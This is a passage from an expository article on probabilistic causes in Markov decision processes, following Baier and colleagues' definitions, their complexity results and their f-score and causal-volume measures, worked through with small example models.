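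The argument fails for global causes in MDPs because it assumes that the scheduler makes the effect as unlikely as possible after every state in the set. When the candidate is a single state, the scheduler may do anything after the others. Suppose a run goes to c1, to c2 or to a harmless end with probability 1/3 each. In both c1 and c2, one action leads to the effect with probability 1/4 and another makes it certain. The effect never happens without a visit to c1 or c2, so reaching the pair multiplies its probability by 3/2 under every scheduler, and the pair is a global cause. But if the scheduler chooses the first action in c1 and the second in c2, the effect has probability 1/4 after c1 and 1/12 + 1/3 = 5/12 overall. This disqualifies c1, and the reverse choices disqualify c2. The argument does hold for strict causes, so testing every state shows quickly whether a strict cause exists.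 If no state passes, there may still be a global cause.

Checking whether a given set is a global cause is harder than testing a single state. After a single state, the lowest probability of the effect is a fixed number. After a set, it is an average that depends on how often the scheduler sends runs to each member. Baier and colleagues describe a scheduler by the expected number of times it takes each action in each state. These numbers must satisfy linear equations, because the expected visits to a state equal the expected arrivals there, plus one for the start. (The algorithm first collapses any part of the model in which a run could circle forever, so that the numbers are finite.)

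Let x(c) be the expected visits to c, which equal the probability of reaching it because a run in the altered model visits at most one state of the set. Let x(C) be the sum of these over the set, w(c) the lowest probability of the effect from c, and u the probability that the effect happens without the cause. A scheduler that can reach C disqualifies it if

$$(1-x(C))\sum_{c\in C}x(c)\,w(c)\;\le\;x(C)\,u$$

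This is the single-state inequality reversed, with the average in place of v. The unknowns now multiply one another, so the system is quadratic.

In the conference paper, Baier and colleagues proved only that a computer can solve the problem with polynomial memory, which may still take exponential time. In the journal version, they place it in coNP, so every set that fails the test has a short proof of failure that a computer can check quickly. They leave open whether a fast algorithm exists, but point out that solving quadratic systems of a similar, non-convex shape is NP-hard in general. This is weak evidence against a fast algorithm, because the same shape arises for a single state, where the fast test works.

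### Effects and causes that concern whole runs

The journal version also covers effects that describe a whole infinite run, such as "the server eventually stops answering for good". As with Markov chains, the method combines the model with an automaton that recognises the effect, which reduces the problem to the earlier case of reaching certain states. The test for global causes works as before.

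The fast method for strict causes no longer applies, because the combined model has a separate copy of a state c for each state the automaton may be in when the run reaches c. Testing c means testing all its copies together as a global cause. The broader definition also allows some trivial causes. For instance, if the effect is "the run reaches E", then E itself can count as a cause. When Baier and colleagues look for good causes, they therefore require that the effect is not already certain when the cause happens.

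A cause may also be a property of runs, such as "three failed logins in a row", provided that some finite beginning of the run settles that it has happened. To check a global cause of this kind, it is enough to add a second automaton. A strict cause is much harder to check because every beginning that completes the cause must raise the effect's probability by itself, and a scheduler can choose actions based on the route a run has taken. In one example, the state c is a strict cause of the effect, but a scheduler can choose one action if the run reached c through state b and another if it did not. The route through b then does not raise the effect's probability, which is 1/2 both after that route and overall.

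| Cause | Effect | Checking a strict cause | Checking a global cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of states | Set of states | polynomial | in coNP |
| Set of states | Property of runs | in coNP | in coNP |
| Property of runs | Property of runs | no known method | in coNP |

Baier and colleagues are not much troubled by the missing method, because they find it more natural to say that one property as a whole causes another than to say that every possible way of realising the first property causes the second.

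### When nothing counts as a cause

The main objection to the definition is that it often leaves an effect with no cause. Baier and colleagues raise this objection themselves and call their condition "fairly strong". A single scheduler disqualifies a candidate cause if it can reach that cause and makes the effect either certain or impossible. For example, in a model of a flight where the pilot can crash the plane at will, one scheduler has the pilot wait to see whether an engine fails and then crash either way. The probability of a crash is then 1 with or without engine failure, so engine failure does not count as a cause of crashes.

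In their conclusion, they suggest a weaker condition, under which the cause must never lower the probability of the effect and must raise it under at least one scheduler. This would solve the problem of the pilot who always crashes, but not that of a pilot who crashes only when the engines work.

They mainly respond by restricting the schedulers. An engineer describes the permitted patterns of choice, such as "alternate between α and β in state s", with a finite automaton and combines it with the MDP, so that only schedulers that follow these patterns remain. Engineers can compare several such scenarios while designing a system, or use log files after a failure to find out which actions the system took.

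Restricting the schedulers can change whether something counts as a cause. In the example with memory, if the scheduler must repeat whatever action it chose on its first visit to s, any run that reaches c has chosen β and will keep choosing it until the effect happens. The effect then has probability 1 after c and at most 1/2 overall, so c becomes a cause. The causal claim therefore depends on whether the restriction is justified. It is easy to justify ruling out pilots who crash on purpose, but much harder to justify limits on an unpredictable environment, whose unpredictability was the reason for considering every scheduler. *Formal Quality Measures for Predictors in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Klüppelholz and colleagues, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no answer with the share of memoryless schedulers under which a set is a cause.

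### Comparing actions

Engineers may also want to know whether an action makes a failure more likely, which requires comparing schedulers. Rayna Dimitrova, Bernd Finkbeiner and Hazem Torfah's 2020 paper on PHL, a temporal logic for MDPs, includes an example formula that compares the probability of the effect under schedulers that take a certain action with its probability under schedulers that do not. Baier and colleagues knew of no other earlier work on probabilistic causes in MDPs.

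They show that their own definition can answer the same question if the engineer first rebuilds the model. To test action α in state s, the engineer makes two copies of the MDP, the first with only α available in s and the second with every action except α available there. A new start state leads to s in each copy with probability 1/2. Action α raises the probability of the effect if s in the first copy is a strict cause of the effect in either copy. In their example, α leads to the effect with probability 1/4 and the alternative never does. The effect's probability is therefore 1/4 from s in the first copy and 1/8 overall, so α counts as a cause.

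This is a demanding test, because the scheduler may behave differently in the two copies. Action α passes only if the effect is more likely after α, even when later choices make it as unlikely as possible, than without α when they make it as likely as possible. But the even split works like a randomised trial, because no earlier event can influence both the choice of action and the effect, as low pressure influences both the barometer and the storm. If "hold the needle still" were an action at the start of the barometer model, a storm would have probability 0.45 in both copies, so the action would correctly make no difference.

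When α is compared with β in the rebuilt model of the coin example, the effect has probability 1 after α and 5/8 overall, the same 5/8 that disqualified c. So α is a cause of the effect, although c is not.

The construction works only if a run can never return to s. Otherwise the first copy would force α on every visit, when the question may be about taking α just once. The modem returns to its sending state after a failed attempt, so the construction cannot show that fast mode makes a loss more likely, even though "always fast" loses the message twice as often as "always slow".

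## Measuring how well a cause predicts its effect

Some causes precede very few occurrences of their effect, unlike p-causes, which precede almost all of them. Suppose a fault occurs in 1% of runs and always makes a machine fail, while 10% of the other runs fail. The fault raises the probability of failure from about 11% to 100%, so it is a strict cause, but it precedes only about 9% of failures.

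In their 2024 journal paper, Baier and colleagues use measures from statistics to tell good causes from poor ones. They treat a cause C as a classifier that predicts the effect E if a run reaches C and predicts no effect otherwise. Each run is then a true positive, false positive, true negative or false negative.

| | Effect happens | Effect does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Run reaches the cause | true positive (tp) | false positive (fp) |
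| Run never reaches the cause | false negative (fn) | true negative (tn) |

Let tp, fp, fn and tn be the probabilities of these outcomes. The measures are

$$\text{precision}=\frac{tp}{tp+fp}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{tp}{tp+fn}\qquad \text{coverage ratio}=\frac{tp}{fn}$$

$$\text{f-score}=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\,tp}{2\,tp+fp+fn}$$

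Precision is the probability of the effect given the cause, and recall is the probability of the cause given the effect. The f-score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. The rare fault has perfect precision but low recall, so its f-score is only 0.17.

In the earlier Markov chain, a third of runs reach c1, which always leads to the effect, and another third reach c2, which leads to it with probability 1/4. Predicting the effect from both c1 and c2 therefore gives higher recall but lower precision than predicting it from c1 alone.

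| Cause | Precision | Recall | Coverage ratio | f-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {c1}, strict | 1 | 2/3 | 2 | 4/5 |
| {c1, c2}, global only | 5/8 | 5/6 | 5 | 5/7 |

Adding c2 catches more occurrences of the effect but brings false alarms, and by the f-score it isn't worth it.

The f-score leaves out true negatives, so it can give a useless predictor a high score. If a system fails 90% of the time, an alarm that sounds in every run has an f-score of 0.95. Baier and colleagues mention an alternative, the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four outcomes. Its numerator is tp · tn − fp · fn, which is positive exactly when reaching C raises the probability of the effect.

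### The worst scheduler

In a Markov decision process, all four probabilities depend on the scheduler. The 2024 paper therefore defines a cause's recall, coverage ratio and f-score as the lowest value each takes under any scheduler for which it is defined. This matches the definition of a cause, whose conditions must also hold under every scheduler.

Baier and colleagues prove that recall and f-score are both 0 if some scheduler can produce the effect without ever reaching the cause, which makes this a harsh standard. In their example, c is a cause, but another action available at the start never leads to c and still produces the effect with probability 1/4. Because a scheduler can take this action, c has a recall and f-score of 0, however well it predicts the effect under other schedulers.

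The measures are at least easy to compute. The worst scheduler makes the effect as unlikely as possible once a run has reached the cause, and existing polynomial algorithms then find the lowest recall. The coverage ratio follows from it, because 1/recall = 1 + 1/(coverage ratio). For the f-score, Baier and colleagues needed a new method, which starts from the identity

$$\frac{2}{\text{f-score}}-2=\frac{fp+fn}{tp}$$

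The scheduler with the most wrong predictions per true positive therefore has the lowest f-score. To find it, the algorithm sends every run that does not end in a true positive back to the start, and counts the wrong predictions made before the first true positive. If each attempt ends in a wrong prediction with probability x and in a true positive with probability y, the expected count is x/y. Maximising an expected count of this kind is a standard problem, solvable in polynomial time. For {c1, c2}, the count is (1/4 + 1/12)/(5/12) = 4/5, which gives the f-score of 2/(2 + 4/5) = 5/7 in the table.

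### Finding the best cause

A strict cause with the best recall is easy to find. An algorithm collects every state that is a cause by itself and keeps those that a run can reach without passing through another such state. Every run that reaches some strict cause also reaches this "canonical" cause, so no strict cause has better recall or a better coverage ratio.

The canonical cause may predict the effect too early to have the best f-score. In one Markov chain, half of all runs reach s1, and three quarters of those go on to s2, which always leads to the effect. Another quarter of all runs reach the effect by a different route. The canonical cause is {s1}, with precision 3/4 and recall 3/5. Using {s2} instead keeps the recall at 3/5 but raises the precision to 1, so the f-score rises from 0.67 to 0.75.

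In a Markov chain, a polynomial algorithm can find the strict cause with the best f-score by treating each candidate state as a choice between sounding the alarm and waiting. In an MDP, the problem becomes a game in which one player chooses the cause and an opponent chooses the actions. Baier and colleagues use this game to show that deciding whether some strict cause has an f-score above a given threshold is in both NP and coNP. The problem is therefore unlikely to be NP-hard, but they give no polynomial algorithm for it.

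Global causes are harder because whether a state can be included depends on the other states in the set. In the chain with c1 and c2, the effect is more likely than average after c1, which adds 1/3 × (1 − 1/2) = 1/6 to the set's margin. The effect is less likely than average after c2, so including it subtracts 1/3 × (1/2 − 1/4) = 1/12. The remaining margin is 1/12, so the pair is still a global cause. With many states like c2, achieving the best recall means covering as much of the effect as possible while keeping the margin positive. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, and Baier and colleagues use it to prove that finding the best global cause is NP-hard even in Markov chains shaped like trees.

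| Task | Strict causes | Global causes |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the measures for a given cause | polynomial | polynomial |
| Find the best recall or coverage ratio | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Find the best f-score in a Markov chain | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Find the best f-score in an MDP | polynomial memory | NP-hard, polynomial memory |

Strict causes lose some of this advantage when the effect is a property of whole runs. Finding the best recall then takes a polynomial-time algorithm that can call an NP solver. When the cause is also a property of runs, a best global cause may not exist.

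Oura and Ito extend the search for the best recall to models with uncertain transition probabilities, where the cause with the best recall can depend on the values of those probabilities. They therefore look for a collection of sets and calculate the probability that it contains a strict cause with the best recall.

### Averaging over schedulers

The worst case is a poor measure of a predictor when nobody is trying to make the prediction fail. In a talk at the AAAI conference in March 2025, Baier and colleagues called the best and worst schedulers "corner cases". Their conference paper instead averages over all memoryless schedulers, including those that choose at random. It also applies the measures to any set of states that might serve as a predictor, even if the set is not a cause.

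A memoryless scheduler is a list x of probabilities, one for each action in each state. If P is the set of all such lists and Qₓ(C) is the quality of C under x, the average is

$$\int_P Q_x(C)\,dx\;\Big/\int_P 1\,dx$$

This gives equal weight to every way of dividing the probability among the actions in a state.

Baier and colleagues illustrate the average with a small message network. The sender passes a message to node A with probability 2/3 and to node B with probability 1/3, and each node either delivers or loses it. The engineer knows only that the probability of loss is between 1/4 and 1/2 at A and between 1/2 and 1 at B. Each bound becomes an action. At A, action α loses the message with probability 1/2 and γ with probability 1/4. At B, action β loses it with probability 1/2 and δ with probability 1.

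Suppose the scheduler chooses α with probability p and β with probability q. Node A then loses a message with probability (1 + p)/4 and node B with probability 1 − q/2, so random choices cover every value between the bounds. With A as the predictor of a loss, tp = (1 + p)/6, fp = (3 − p)/6 and fn = (2 − q)/6. With B as the predictor, tp = (2 − q)/6, fp = q/6 and fn = (1 + p)/6. The average f-scores are

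$$A:\ \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\frac{2+2p}{7+p-q}\,dp\,dq\approx 0.43\qquad B:\ \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\frac{4-2q}{5+p-q}\,dp\,dq\approx 0.60$$

On average, then, B is the better predictor. The four schedulers that make no random choices show how much the average conceals.

| Actions | Loss after A | Loss after B | Loss overall | f-score of A | f-score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α, β | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
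| α, δ | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| γ, β | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| γ, δ | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.29 | 0.80 |

Under α and β, each node loses half its messages, and A has the higher f-score only because twice as many messages pass through it.

### Causal volume

The 2025 paper also uses causal volume to measure how often a predictor behaves like a cause. The causal volume of a set of states is the fraction of memoryless schedulers under which reaching the set raises the probability of the effect. The strict and global versions of this measure are the same for single states.

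In the network, B raises the probability of a loss if

$$1-\frac{q}{2}>\frac{3+p-q}{6},\quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p+2q<3$$

The inequality p + 2q < 3 holds for every scheduler except the one that always chooses α and β. A single scheduler has no weight in the average, so B has causal volume 1. B still fails the definition that requires probability-raising under every scheduler, because under that scheduler a loss has probability 1/2 both after B and overall. For A the inequality is reversed, and no scheduler satisfies p + 2q > 3, so A has causal volume 0. Reaching A makes a loss less likely under every scheduler but one, which cannot be inferred from A's average f-score of 0.43.

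Causal volume partly answers the objection that one perverse scheduler can disqualify an obvious cause. But it leaves out schedulers with memory, which can matter a great deal. Baier and colleagues justify the restriction on the grounds that, in models where runs cannot loop forever, memoryless schedulers can approximate any scheduler's probability of reaching a given set of states. This argument does not cover comparisons between what happens before and after the cause.

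The modem is a counterexample if its model has a separate state for a failed attempt. Under a memoryless scheduler, a failure never changes the probability of losing the message, so its causal volume is 0. But a user might start in slow mode and switch to fast mode after a failure. The probability of a loss is then about 0.06 at the start and 0.11 after a failed attempt. An engineer could include such schedulers by giving the model two copies of each state, one before the cause and one after it. This would also change which schedulers are averaged over.

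### Counting the same action twice

The uniform average also depends on how the engineer writes the model down, a weakness that Baier and colleagues do not discuss. If the engineer lists action γ twice at node A, the network's possible behavior stays the same, but three actions now share the probability at A, and the average value of p falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The average f-score of A drops from 0.43 to about 0.39, while that of B rises from 0.60 to about 0.62. With four identical copies each of α and β, the ranking reverses, to about 0.51 for A and 0.48 for B.

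Listing an action twice happens not to change the causal volumes in the network, but it can change others. In the earlier coin example, reaching c raises the probability of the effect only if the scheduler chooses α with probability below 1/3, so the causal volume of c is 1/3. Listing α twice lowers it to 1/9, and listing β twice raises it to 5/9.

Deleting exact duplicates is easy, but it doesn't help when two actions are almost identical. The average is easiest to defend where the actions are bounds on an unknown probability, as in the network, because averaging then means treating every value between the bounds as equally likely. It is much harder to justify giving equal weight to every way a pilot might fly a plane.

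### What a computer can calculate

Exact averages and causal volumes are usually infeasible to compute. Baier and colleagues note that computing the volume of a polytope, a flat-sided shape in many dimensions, is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. For global causes, the set of probability-raising schedulers may not even be a polytope, because its boundary can be curved.

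They suggest Monte Carlo estimates instead. A program draws memoryless schedulers at random, solves a system of linear equations for each and averages the results. This works well for a causal volume, since 10,000 draws are enough to estimate any fraction to within about one percentage point with 95% confidence, regardless of the model's size. But the draws would almost certainly not include the one scheduler that disqualifies B.

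An engineer may only want to know whether reaching C raises the probability of the effect under at least one scheduler. For a single state c, the algorithm makes the effect as likely as possible after c and as unlikely as possible overall, then compares the two probabilities. For a global cause with several states, Baier and colleagues show that the problem is in NP. The scheduler may need memory of whether the run has reached the cause, so a positive answer does not guarantee a causal volume above 0, as in the modem example.

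For strict causes with several states, they give a polynomial-time test. It finds the highest probability p* that the effect can have after any state in C, then assigns p* to every state in C. The pair passes if the lowest overall probability of the effect is then below p*. As published, this test is too lenient. In the chain with c1 and c2, p* is 1 and the altered chain gives the effect a probability of 2/3 + 1/12 = 3/4, so the pair passes. It should fail, because the chain has no choices and reaching c2 lowers the probability of the effect.

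The problem can still be solved in polynomial time, because a program can repeat the test using each state's highest probability of the effect as a threshold t. For each threshold, it rules out actions that could lead to a state of C where the effect's probability cannot reach t. It then assigns each remaining state of C the higher of t and that state's own minimum probability. For the test to succeed, at least one threshold must leave part of C reachable and the lowest overall probability below t.

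### Evidence of use

Baier and colleagues present the 2025 measures as a response to the growing complexity of AI systems. They argue that most such systems cannot be designed to rule out failure, and that certificates then give too little insight to predict their behaviour, so it becomes important to predict failures early and precisely. However, their examples are the two-node network and a version of the rock-throwing story, not an AI system. To apply the measures to an AI system, an engineer would first need an MDP that describes its behaviour.

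Neither the conference paper nor its extended version, which adds proofs, reports an experiment, a software tool or a case study. Oura and Ito's robot simulation uses strict causes, but on a grid of 100 cells and without the averages or causal volumes. How well those measures would identify useful warnings in a large system is still unknown.
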